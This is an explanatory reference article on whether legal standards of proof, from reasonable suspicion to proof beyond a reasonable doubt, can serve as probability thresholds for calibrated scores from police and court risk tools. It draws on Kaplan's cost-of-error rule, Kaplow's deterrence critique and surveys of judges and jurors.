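# Legal standards of proof as calibration targets for AI decision support

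## What are standards of proof, and what is a calibrated model?

A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before a police officer, judge or jury may act on a claim. The standard rises with what is at stake for the person concerned. In the United States, an officer needs less evidence to stop someone on the street than to arrest them, and a jury needs much more to convict them. Police and courts now also use software for many of these decisions. Face recognition systems suggest a name for the person in a picture, and risk tools estimate a defendant's chance of rearrest. Most such tools return a numerical score.

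A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 turn out positive. The proposal to use legal standards as calibration targets treats each standard as a probability that can be compared with a calibrated score. If probable cause, the American standard for an arrest, amounted to a probability of 0.4, then an officer with a calibrated score of 0.45 would have probable cause and an officer with a score of 0.35 would not. Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about whether legal standards are probabilities long before police had such tools.

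### The burden and the standard

Lawyers often use "burden of proof" to cover both who must prove a claim and how strongly they must prove it. Strictly, the burden is only the first, and the second is the standard of proof. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), for example, sales representatives at a food distributor sued for overtime pay, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom federal law exempts. The law put the burden of proving the exemption on the company. The trial judge required clear and convincing evidence and ruled for the workers. The U.S. Supreme Court left the burden on the company but unanimously held that the company needed to show only that the exemption was more likely than not to apply, and sent the case back.

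### The American ladder

The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, puts the hunch at the bottom of its ranking, where it permits nothing. Its example is an officer who stopped two airport travellers because they carried similar bags, glanced at each other and seemed to be hiding that they were together. The stop turned up cocaine, but the Supreme Court still found the grounds insufficient. A stop has to be justified by the evidence the officer had beforehand, so finding drugs could not make this one lawful.

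Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard that permits any action, and it goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In 1963 a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, watched two men take turns walking past a shop window, looking in and returning to confer, about a dozen times in all. A third man joined them briefly. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he approached the three and patted down their coats, and he found revolvers on two of them. The trial court thought that calling this probable cause for an arrest would stretch the facts, but the Supreme Court upheld the search without probable cause. It held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with rational inferences from them, warrant the intrusion. Each thing the men did was innocent by itself, but together their actions justified investigating.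 Under this standard, an officer may detain someone briefly to investigate and, if he reasonably believes that the person is armed and dangerous, may feel the outer clothing for weapons. He may not use the pat-down to look for other evidence.

To meet that test, an officer must have enough suspicion and be able to state the grounds for it. On its face, the test would rule out hunches that were right nine times in ten if the officer could not say what he had seen.

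Probable cause is a stricter standard than reasonable suspicion. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, requires it for a warrant, and police need it for an arrest. The Supreme Court has described it as a "fair probability" or a "substantial chance" of criminal activity. The Congressional Research Service cites a case in which an officer found cocaine in a car and could arrest all three occupants because any or all of them might have possessed it, even though nothing pointed to one of them in particular. The briefing places both probable cause and reasonable suspicion below 50%, although courts have mostly declined to set a figure.

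Preponderance of the evidence requires a fact to be more probable than not, meaning a probability above 50%. This standard applies in most civil suits and to some decisions in criminal cases. For example, a federal judge choosing a sentence may rely on an aggravating fact that is more likely than not, even though the jury had to apply a much stricter standard to convict.

Clear and convincing evidence lies between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose this standard for indefinite commitment to a mental hospital. Frank Addington, whose mother had asked a Texas court to commit him, conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The highest court in Texas thought a preponderance sufficient, and Addington wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The justices reasoned that a preponderance splits the risk of error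 about equally between the two sides, and that a person facing confinement should not have to bear half of that risk. But they thought the criminal standard suited "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused did the act, and doubted that a state could ever prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts also apply the middle standard, or something close to it, to deportation, loss of citizenship and the ending of parental rights, and federal judges use it when they detain a defendant before trial as a danger to others.

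The reasoning in Addington's case is hard to reconcile with reading the standards as pure measures of confidence. The Court chose a lower standard partly because the higher one would be too hard to meet. It described even the criminal standard as a compromise between what can be proved and what protects the individual. A number derived only from the harm of each kind of mistake would leave out the difficulty of proof.

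Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the highest standard, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) made it a constitutional requirement for every fact that makes up a crime. In that case, a New York family court had found that a twelve-year-old boy took $112 from a woman's pocketbook, which exposed him to up to six years in a training school. His lawyer objected that the evidence did not exclude a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but applied the lower standard set by state law: "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The choice of standard therefore decided the outcome, and the Supreme Court reversed. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt does not require certainty, so a jury may convict even if some far-fetched doubt remains.

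English trials use two standards of proof. Courts decide civil claims on the balance of probabilities, the English name for preponderance of the evidence. In criminal trials, the jury must be sure of guilt to convict, which is the modern wording of "beyond reasonable doubt".

Justice John Marshall Harlan explained what a standard of proof is in a separate opinion in the New York case, and later courts have adopted his account. He argued that a judge or jury can never know for certain what happened, only form a belief about what probably happened, and that the standard is an instruction about how confident society thinks they should be. He based the choice of standard on the relative harm of convicting the innocent and freeing the guilty, a comparison that decision theorists turn into a threshold. Yet he called the legal phrases "quantitatively imprecise" and quoted the evidence scholar John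 Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of human belief.

### Scores, calibration and discrimination

A model's score is a number, but it need not be a probability. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give the example of the support vector machine, a classifier whose raw output is a distance from a dividing line. Developers can convert such scores into probabilities by fitting a curve that relates scores to known outcomes in cases the model did not see in training. The same method works on a model that outputs probabilities but is overconfident, as many are.

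The definition of calibration is short. Let Y be 1 if the claim about a case is true and 0 if it is false, and let S be the score. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that the score can take,

P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p.

In other words, among the cases that receive the score p, the share that turn out positive is p. Weather forecasters checked their forecasts this way before there were computers. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a record of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, and these five rows cover 99 of them.

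| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Times it rained | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |

The first three rows fit well. In the fourth it rained more often than forecast, but there were only fifteen forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who announced a 45% chance fifteen times would see rain on eight or more of those days about a third of the time. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions, so it cannot be judged from a single forecast. Chance also affects the high scores that matter most in court, and among 100 cases scored at 0.95 it will commonly move the observed share by two percentage points in either direction. The forecaster found out the next day whether he had been right. The police lack that advantage, because nobody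 learns for certain whether every acquitted defendant was innocent.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose that 1,000 people pass a checkpoint and 100 of them carry an illegal weapon. The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the population being scored, is 10%. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the people with that score are armed, but it is useless for deciding whom to search. A second model gives 200 people a score of 0.40, and 80 of them are armed. It gives the other 800 a score of 0.025, and 20 of them are armed. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but its scores show which people are more likely to be armed.

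Statisticians call this second ability discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The term does not refer here to unequal treatment. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. The model that gives everyone the base rate has an AUC of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and the rival model has about 0.83.

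A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If a developer doubled all of the rival's scores, to 0.80 and 0.05, the ranking and the AUC would not change. But an official who searched everyone with a score above 0.5, believing they were more likely than not to be armed, would search 200 people and be wrong about 120 of them. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that a model is calibrated. A score threshold matches a legal standard only if the scores are calibrated, and it is useful only if the model also discriminates well.

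### From a result to a probability

If officers search the 200 people whom the rival model scores at 0.40, they find a weapon on 80. The hit rate, which is the share of flagged cases in which the flag is right, is therefore 40%. Vendors and courts often confuse the hit rate with other figures. The clearest way to keep them apart is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a result occurs when the claim is true than when it is false. The model flags 80 of the 100 armed people (80%) and 120 of the 900 unarmed people (about 13%), so its likelihood ratio is 6.

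Bayes' theorem connects these quantities. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds,

where the prior odds are the odds on the claim before the new evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. At the checkpoint the prior odds are 1 to 9, the flag multiplies them by 6, and odds of 6 to 9 are the 40% that the officers find.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example involving blood from a crime scene. An expert testifies that the defendant's blood matches, and that someone who was not the source would match by coincidence 5% of the time. The true source would certainly or almost certainly match, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.05, or 20. If the other evidence gave the defendant a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 20 gives posterior odds of 20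 to 99, or a probability of about 17%.

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match. Many people commit it when they hear "5% chance of a coincidental match" and conclude that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. The match would justify 95% only if the defendant had been about 49% likely to be the source before the blood test. If he were one of 10,000 people in a town, with no other evidence against him, the same match would raise the probability to about 0.2%. That is still about twenty times higher than before the test, so a defence lawyer would also be wrong to call the match worthless.

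The theorem also explains why a model calibrated in one place can be miscalibrated in another. If the checkpoint moves to a district where 1% of people are armed, and the flag keeps its likelihood ratio of 6, the posterior odds fall to 6 to 99, a probability of roughly 6%, but the model still prints 0.40. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct for this, but an officer can't do so from the printed score alone.

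### What a mapping needs

To turn a standard of proof into a threshold on a score, three conditions have to hold.

The standard must correspond to a number. Proponents of legal probabilism, the view that probabilities can capture legal proof, suggest above 0.5 for a preponderance of the evidence, perhaps 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and about 0.95 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes legal probabilism as a minority view among legal scholars, and no court is bound to follow the figures proposed for the two higher standards.

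The score must also be a probability of the same thing the legal standard applies to, because better calibration cannot correct a mismatch between the two. A perfectly calibrated forecast of rearrest gives the probability of rearrest, but a judge deciding on detention must assess danger. Similarly, a face recognition score measures how alike two pictures are, while an arrest requires grounds to think that this person committed the crime.

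Finally, a high probability must be enough to meet the standard. McFadden had to give his reasons in addition to being probably right, and philosophers have constructed cases in which a defendant is 99% likely to be guilty but a conviction still seems wrong. If the law requires something besides probability, a score could pass any threshold and the evidence could still fail to meet the standard. The rest of this reference examines whether each of the three conditions holds.

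## How can the costs of error set a probability threshold?

The usual proposal for turning a standard of proof into a probability threshold is to set the number according to the harm that each kind of mistake does. The American law professor John Kaplan set out the argument in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Justice Harlan cited the article two years later in his opinion in *In re Winship*, the case of a boy accused of stealing $112.

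### Kaplan's rule

Kaplan treated a verdict as a decision under uncertainty, in which either choice may turn out to be wrong. Let p be the probability of guilt, C_FP the cost of a false positive (convicting an innocent person) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (acquitting a guilty one). Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and acquitting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Koppl (2018) restates Kaplan's rule as an instruction to convict only when acquittal would cost more than it saves, which means when

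p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 0.9. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his ten to one is read as a ratio of costs, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Two earlier English judges chose other ratios: Matthew Hale's five to one gives 0.83, and John Fortescue's twenty to one gives 0.95.

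The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected number of wrong verdicts, whatever the mix of cases. A juror who cared only about finding the truth would therefore have no reason to demand more than 0.5 in a criminal trial. The natural reason to set a higher threshold is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

Each cost in the formula is a difference between two outcomes. C_FP is how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit him, and C_FN is how much worse it is to acquit a guilty person than to convict him. If a correct conviction has benefits, such as preventing a violent man from hurting others, those benefits raise C_FN and lower the threshold. If a penalty were so cruel that freeing even a guilty person would be better than imposing it, C_FN would be negative, and no amount of proof would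 justify a conviction.

Conversely, a threshold t implies that a false positive is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. A threshold of 0.95 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt therefore implies a ratio of nineteen to one, and 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence implies three or four to one. If reasonable suspicion and probable cause lie below 50%, they imply that acting against the wrong person is less harmful than failing to act against the right one, which is easier to defend for a two-minute stop than for a night in a cell.

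### The same rule in machine learning

Developers face Kaplan's problem whenever they have to turn a model's probability into a yes or a no, and they use the same formula, under the name cost-sensitive classification. Richard Berk, an American criminologist and statistician who builds forecasts for probation and parole agencies, asks officials beforehand how many people they would accept flagging wrongly to avoid missing one who goes on to commit a serious crime. If they answer ten, C_FN is ten times C_FP, and the threshold for flagging someone is 1/11, or about a 9% chance of a future serious crime. The same ten-to-one ratio gives a threshold of about 91% for convicting a defendant, because there the wrongful conviction is the worse mistake.

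A developer can apply such a ratio by moving the threshold and leaving the probabilities unchanged. Many developers instead count each missed offender ten times during training, which changes the scores. A person whose real chance is 1 in 11 has odds of 1 to 10. The weighting multiplies those odds by ten, so the model outputs 0.5. Both methods lead to the same decisions, but an official who took the 0.5 for an even chance would overstate the risk more than fivefold.

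Kaplan's rule takes p as given, and a system's score can stand in for p only if it is calibrated. Suppose that a system adopts Blackstone's ratio of ten to one and acts on scores of 0.91 and above, but only 80% of the cases scored at 0.91 turn out positive. The odds at the threshold are then 80 to 20, so the system in effect applies a ratio of four to one. Under the ratio it adopted, acting on these cases does more harm than leaving them alone. If it acts against 100 people with that score, it makes 20 false positives at ten units of harm each, for a total of 200. Leaving all of them alone would produce 80 false negatives at one unit each, for a total of 80.

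Calibration errors far from the threshold do less damage. If a model outputs 0.30 for cases with a true rate of 0.45, those cases still fall on the correct side of the 0.91 threshold. The developer of a tool with one fixed use should therefore test calibration most thoroughly near its threshold. A tool that serves several standards needs to be accurate near each standard's threshold.

### A cost ratio is not a ratio of errors

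Michael DeKay showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on the probability threshold, on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones, and on what share of defendants are guilty. Many lawyers have therefore been wrong to assume that a threshold of 0.91 would produce Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people acquitted for every innocent person convicted.

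Suppose that 200 defendants come to trial, every probability of guilt is perfectly calibrated, and the threshold for conviction is 0.91. Half of the defendants have a probability of 0.95, so the court convicts them, and 5 of those 100 are innocent. The court acquits the other 100, who fall below the threshold. The number of guilty people among those acquitted depends on their probability of guilt.

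| Probability of guilt in the acquitted half | False convictions | False acquittals | False acquittals per false conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the court convicts five innocent people and frees only two guilty ones, although the threshold is the same. That threshold is still the best one for someone who treats Blackstone's ratio as a view about costs. If a false conviction costs ten units and a false acquittal costs one, the errors in that row cost 52. To avoid the five false convictions, the court would have to acquit everyone in the first group too, which would bring the number of guilty people acquitted to 97 and the cost to 97. DeKay concludes that the problem is wanting a fixed ratio of errors, not using a threshold.

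The first row shows that a high threshold can lead to more mistakes in total. With a threshold of 0.5, the court would convict everyone and make 45 mistakes instead of 65, but each would put an innocent person in prison. If the probabilities are calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 limits the expected error rate for both convictions and acquittals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the court should expect at most 10% of its convictions and at most 90% of its acquittals to be wrong.

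The same confusion can affect the design of a risk tool. An agency that says it would accept ten needless flags for each missed offender may mean that, in a borderline case, it considers missing an offender ten times as bad as a needless flag. This cost ratio sets the threshold at about 0.09. Or the agency may mean that it wants the year's results to contain ten needless flags for every missed offender. A developer who tunes the tool to produce those totals may end up with a threshold far from 0.09.

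In 1971, Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe pointed out that the cost of a mistake may depend on how strong the case looked. Convicting an innocent man on thin evidence seems worse than convicting one when all the evidence pointed to his guilt. Tribe thought the formula might then give more than one threshold. DeKay later showed that it gives exactly one threshold between 0 and 1 if both costs change linearly with the probability of guilt.

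### Deterrence and lawful conduct

Kaplan's rule addresses what to do with a defendant who is already in court. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that most law exists to influence people before they reach court. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, because people who commit them can expect punishment more often. It also chills lawful conduct that looks like an offence. Doctors who fear mistaken malpractice verdicts, for example, may turn away high-risk patients. For Kaplow, the threshold is best set where lowering it slightly would do as much harm by chilling lawful conduct as it would do good by deterring harmful acts.

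He works through an example in which a slightly lower threshold raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. The change deters only people who stood to gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If each act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 for each one deterred. The same change raises the expected sanction for a similar-looking lawful act from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each lawful act deterred. Whether the change is worthwhile therefore depends on how many acts of each kind it deters. If it deterred 10 harmful acts and 100 lawful ones, the gain of 1,950 would exceed the loss of 1,100, but if it deterred 200 lawful acts, the loss would rise to 2,200 and exceed the gain.

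None of these quantities is the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Kaplow therefore argues that the best threshold could correspond to any probability. It would be very low for acts that are very harmful, easy to deter and unlike anything lawful, and very high for acts that do trivial harm and look like useful activity. He adds that stricter proof can lead to more wrongful convictions. If it weakens deterrence, more crimes occur, the police open more investigations, and more innocent people fall under suspicion. He considers this plausible but doesn't claim that it usually happens.

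The objection is much weaker when the decision concerns future conduct, as when an authority licenses a driver, approves a drug or commits someone to a hospital. The authority mainly wants to prevent harmful acts and permit harmless ones, and it can treat the mix of people who come before it as fixed. Kaplow's condition for the best threshold then reduces to Kaplan's formula, where C_FP is the average benefit lost by forbidding a harmless act and C_FN is the average net harm of allowing a harmful one. Detaining a defendant as dangerous before trial is largely such a decision, and scholars have proposed cost-benefit thresholds for it. A prison sentence is a mixed case because it both deters and incapacitates.

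For convictions, Kaplow gives a legislature good reason to doubt that 0.91 is the right number, but he does not offer a better one. He concedes that the facts his method needs are hard to measure and vary from one kind of case to another. His argument also implies that if people change their behaviour in response to a threshold on a score, the mix of guilty and innocent people who come before the court changes, and a model calibrated on last year's cases may no longer be calibrated on this year's.

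### Can the rule guide a judge?

Even if a legislature specified the costs of error, a judge would still need a probability of guilt to compare with the threshold. Two philosophers recently disagreed in the journal *Quaestio facti* about how much Bayesian methods can help.

Dutch law lets a judge convict only if the lawful evidence has convinced the judge of the defendant's guilt, but it does not say when a judge should be convinced. In *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, Mackor (2025) examined how Dutch courts responded when one side submitted an expert's probability calculation for an entire case. In 2015 an appeal court in The Hague disregarded such a report from the prosecution because it considered the method too uncertain for complex cases. Mackor thinks the court was right to set the report aside but gave the wrong reason, since forensic scientists widely accept the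 method. She objects that an expert who selects and weighs all the evidence takes over the judge's job. She would prefer judges to reach a provisional view in the usual way and then model the case themselves, with a forensic adviser's help, to look for errors in their reasoning. Her research group is studying whether judges can do this. She does not propose a threshold.

Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, replies that such a model still leaves open how a judge should decide, because it contains neither a threshold nor a general rule for the probability of guilt at the start of the trial. He supplies both. He assumes that a verdict should aim only to give people what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment, not to deter crime. He assigns a cost of 0 to a correct verdict, 1 to a false acquittal, and s to a false conviction, where s grows with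 the severity of the punishment. Kaplan's threshold then becomes s / (s + 1). To illustrate, Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. Murder, for which Dutch law allows a fixed term of up to thirty years, has an s of 10 and a threshold of 10/11. Shoplifting, with a maximum of four years and a fine, has an s of about 1.35 and a threshold of about 0.57.

He takes the starting probability from the presumption of innocence and sets it at 1 minus the threshold. The evidence as a whole must then have a likelihood ratio above s², which is 100 for murder and about 1.8 for shoplifting.

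The shoplifting figure is hard to accept. Mackor reports that the Netherlands Forensic Institute uses its weakest phrase, "slightly more likely", for likelihood ratios between 2 and 10. On Günther's numbers, evidence of that strength would be enough to convict someone of shoplifting. His scale also gives any sentence under three years a severity below 1 and therefore a threshold below 0.5, which his theory rules out. Günther offers the numbers only as a proof of concept and leaves the correct scale to later research, so a better scale might remove both problems.

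Günther's starting probability raises a more serious difficulty for calibrated scores. He does not base it on the share of defendants who are guilty, partly because a high enough share would let a judge convict before hearing any evidence. That is a good reason in a courtroom, but a probability that starts from a moral principle will match observed frequencies only by chance. A probability of 0.91 in his theory is therefore a different quantity from a calibrated model's 0.91, and a judge could not compare the model's score with the threshold from his theory.

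Günther and Kaplow also disagree about whether the threshold rises with the gravity of the charge. Günther says it does, because he fixes the cost of a false acquittal at 1 for every crime. Kaplow points out that higher stakes make false acquittals worse too, and that multiplying both costs by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. Their disagreement depends on whether wrongly freeing a murderer is worse than wrongly freeing a shoplifter. Most people would say it is, and Günther can deny it only because he excludes the danger to future victims.

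### Who sets the costs

If each juror supplied the ratio, the threshold would vary with the juror's sympathies. A juror who disliked the defendant might care less about convicting him wrongly and so convict on weaker evidence. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, doubted that mathematical methods had much to offer trials, but he expected lawmakers setting standards for the whole system, rather than jurors in single cases, to use a model like Kaplan's. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a case about parental rights. It held that the standard "necessarily must be calibrated", meaning set, "in advance" so that both sides know how the risk of error is allocated.

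Courts have not set the cost ratio themselves, and DeKay notes that the Supreme Court has never endorsed a particular one. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that American judges refuse to define reasonable doubt yet readily endorse ratios like Blackstone's. They collected such endorsements from the federal courts and all fifty states, and they want courts to calculate a threshold from these ratios and tell jurors the percentage. But a judge who repeats Blackstone's maxim is saying how many guilty people should go free, which is not clearly a statement about costs.

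Scholars also dispute which costs to include. Daniel Epps, in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), traces the maxim's prominence to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and argues that its modern defenders focus too narrowly on the cost of errors in individual cases. The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012), would compare a citizen's risk of being falsely convicted with the risk of becoming a victim of someone wrongly acquitted. Economists who care only about deterrence have a reason to weigh the two errors equally. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) explains that, in the standard theory, convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, because both narrow the gap between what offenders and law-abiding people can expect. Most Americans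 in large national surveys have also rated the two errors as equally bad, which, taken literally, would lower the criminal threshold to 0.5.

A tool that gives yes-or-no answers implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has discussed one. A developer who applies the common default threshold of 0.5 to a calibrated score treats a wrongful flag and a missed offender as equally bad. The police in Durham, England, chose their cost ratio deliberately when they had a tool built to sort arrested people by risk.

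## Have judges put numbers on the standards?

Courts rarely state a standard of proof as a probability, but many judges will give one when researchers ask. Three surveys, the first from around 1970 and the latest finished in 2012, produced almost the same average for the criminal standard. They also found wide disagreement about the standards that govern stops and arrests.

### What judges answer when asked

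*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) draws on a postal survey of American trial judges. The judges had to say how many chances out of ten there must be that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty. About a third of the 1,200 judges replied. The 347 who answered this question gave a mean of 8.9. Of these, 106 said ten out of ten, 58 said eight, and 27 said seven or less.

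The judges also gave a figure for each of fourteen crimes. Their means ran from 9.2 for murder to 8.7 for petty larceny, the theft of low-value property. Under Kaplan's rule, those figures imply that a false conviction is about seven to twelve times as bad as a false acquittal. The judges' threshold rises with the seriousness of the charge, as Günther proposes, but so slightly that their answers fit Kaplow's view better.

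C. M. A. McCauliff sent a longer questionnaire to every federal judge in the country, including the justices of the Supreme Court, and published the results in 1982. The 195 judges who completed it put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90.3% on average. Other judges wrote back that percentages mislead because a standard of proof calls for a judgement of quality, or that judges do not think in such terms.

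The third survey, *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, was published in *Judicature* in 2016. It covered 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who received a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The standard deviation in the table measures how far the judges' answers typically lay from the mean.

| Standard | Mean, 124 judges | Standard deviation | Mean, McCauliff's federal judges |
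|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1% | 22.5 | 30.9% |
| Probable cause | 49.7% | 16.6 | 45.5% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 | 56.0% |
| Substantial probability | 55.3% | 17.6 | not asked |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 | 75.0% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 | 90.3% |

Courts in Washington, D.C., use a less common standard, substantial probability, when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. They place it well above probable cause.

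Judges' mean answer for reasonable doubt is close to the 0.91 derived from Blackstone's ratio, but that may only be because judges know the maxim. A judge who answers "90%" is reporting what he thinks the law requires, and he may convict at a different level in an actual case.

The standard deviations are largest for the three standards that only judges apply. If the answers for probable cause follow a bell curve, about four judges in ten would find probable cause in evidence that makes guilt 45% likely. If a developer set a tool's threshold at the survey mean, many of the judges reviewing the arrests would reject that figure. Whether a judge was elected or appointed made no difference to the answers, and length of service and type of caseload made very little.

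*Legal Standards By The Numbers* also reports that judges "conflate" probable cause with preponderance of the evidence, because the means are only five points apart. Probable cause is clearly the lower standard in law. Nearly all the judges put preponderance just above 50%, while their figures for probable cause were scattered widely on both sides of 50%. The similar means therefore reflect disagreement about probable cause more than a shared mistake. Many judges do set it too high, however. In McCauliff's survey, 88 of the 166 judges who answered placed it at 50% or above. The name may be part of the reason, since an appeal court in Washington has remarked that it is hard to see how cause can be "probable" if the officer's belief need not be more likely true than false.

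All three samples have weaknesses. Judges who disliked the idea of numbers could ignore the two postal surveys. Almost everyone who received the later questionnaire filled it in, but *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes its sample as a convenience sample, meaning the researchers surveyed the judges they could easily reach. None of the three surveys included police officers, who decide whether they have enough evidence for a stop or an arrest before any judge sees the case.

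### Jurors, and instructions with numbers in them

Jurors set the criminal standard lower than judges do, and the civil standard much higher. Simon and Mahan played a recording of a homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois, had them deliberate in small groups, and then asked them the same questions as the judges. The jurors' mean for reasonable doubt was 7.9 out of ten, and eleven of them would have convicted at five or below. For preponderance of the evidence, the judges' most common answer was 5.5, but the jurors' mean was 7.7, almost as high as their mean for reasonable doubt.

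Later studies of lay people give different figures for the criminal standard. Berg, in *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation*, found thresholds of 92 to 94% for criminal cases and 80% for civil ones. In a 1996 experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick with 480 adults eligible for jury service, the mean for the criminal standard was 61%. A small juror survey quoted in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996) gave averages from 79.4% to 93.9%, depending on how the judge's instruction was worded. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami notes that when studies ask people directly for a number, some groups answer around 90% or higher and others far lower, and that individuals within a group also differ a great deal.

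In Simon and Mahan's survey, about a third of judges wanted certainty and another third would have convicted at 80% or less. This contradicts Contarino's claim in *Reasonable Doubt* (2021) that judges, unlike the jurors above, understand the standard uniformly. Many courts nevertheless leave "reasonable doubt" undefined. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, forbids judges and lawyers to define it for jurors, and confirmed the ban in 2023. Buisman (2024) argues in *Definite Convictions* that the undefined phrase fails to protect defendants from uncertain convictions.

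Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested in 1985 whether numbers would work better than words. They gave students acting as jurors one of three standards of proof, either in the usual legal words or as a probability of 51%, 71% or 91%. Stricter wording did not change the verdicts, but students given a higher number found for the side with the burden of proof less often. Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports that combining the number with the legal words also worked.

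Wording can also affect verdicts. In a 1976 experiment with 645 students, Norbert Kerr and colleagues told some that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt, and those students convicted least often. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and listed definitions of key legal terms among the factors with consistent effects. The 1985 result therefore shows that the standard legal phrases fail to convey three distinct levels, but not that all wording fails.

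Stating the standard as a number may not change verdicts. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) told some of 67 law students that "more probable than not" meant 51%. The evidence in the case was a probability of 70%, 51% or 50.01%, and the figure in the instruction did not lead the students to find the defendant liable as the instruction required. They may have felt that a bare statistic was not proof, a reaction that philosophers have studied at length.

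Asking jurors for a probability may also change their verdict. Among the Illinois jurors, 51% of those who only gave a verdict before deliberating said guilty, compared with 38% of those who first estimated the chance that the defendant did it. Among 88 students, the shares were 20% and 9%. Simon and Mahan thought the estimate made people more cautious. Each group had only 32 to 44 members, so chance could explain the differences, but a real effect would matter for software that shows a judge a percentage before asking for a decision.

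### Judges who have used numbers

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in the Eastern District of New York, went further than his colleagues by giving a figure for each standard of proof. Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case, and prosecutors wanted a longer sentence because, they said, he belonged to the Gambino crime family. Weinstein held that they had to prove this by "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", a stricter form of the clear and convincing standard. He put preponderance at just over 50%, clear and convincing evidence above 70%, the stricter form above 80%, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 95% or more.

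Seven government agents testified that Fatico was a member, relying on seventeen informants whom the defence had no chance to question. Weinstein concluded that the probability was "at least 80%" and that the prosecution had met its burden. He estimated that the finding would keep Fatico in a high-security prison for about five more years. Weinstein had already assigned the 80% figure to the standard and did not calculate it from the evidence in his opinion, so it restates his conclusion without independently supporting it.

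Weinstein also asked the judges of his district for their own figures. Nine of the ten put a number on reasonable doubt, ranging from 76% to 95%. Two set it at 80% or lower, so evidence that Weinstein thought just sufficient for a longer sentence would have satisfied them in a criminal trial. One judge placed the stricter middle standard at 90% and reasonable doubt at 85%, reversing their legal order. Solan's *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases* argues from experiments and the language of the instructions that jurors may likewise find "clear and convincing" harder to satisfy than "beyond a reasonable doubt".

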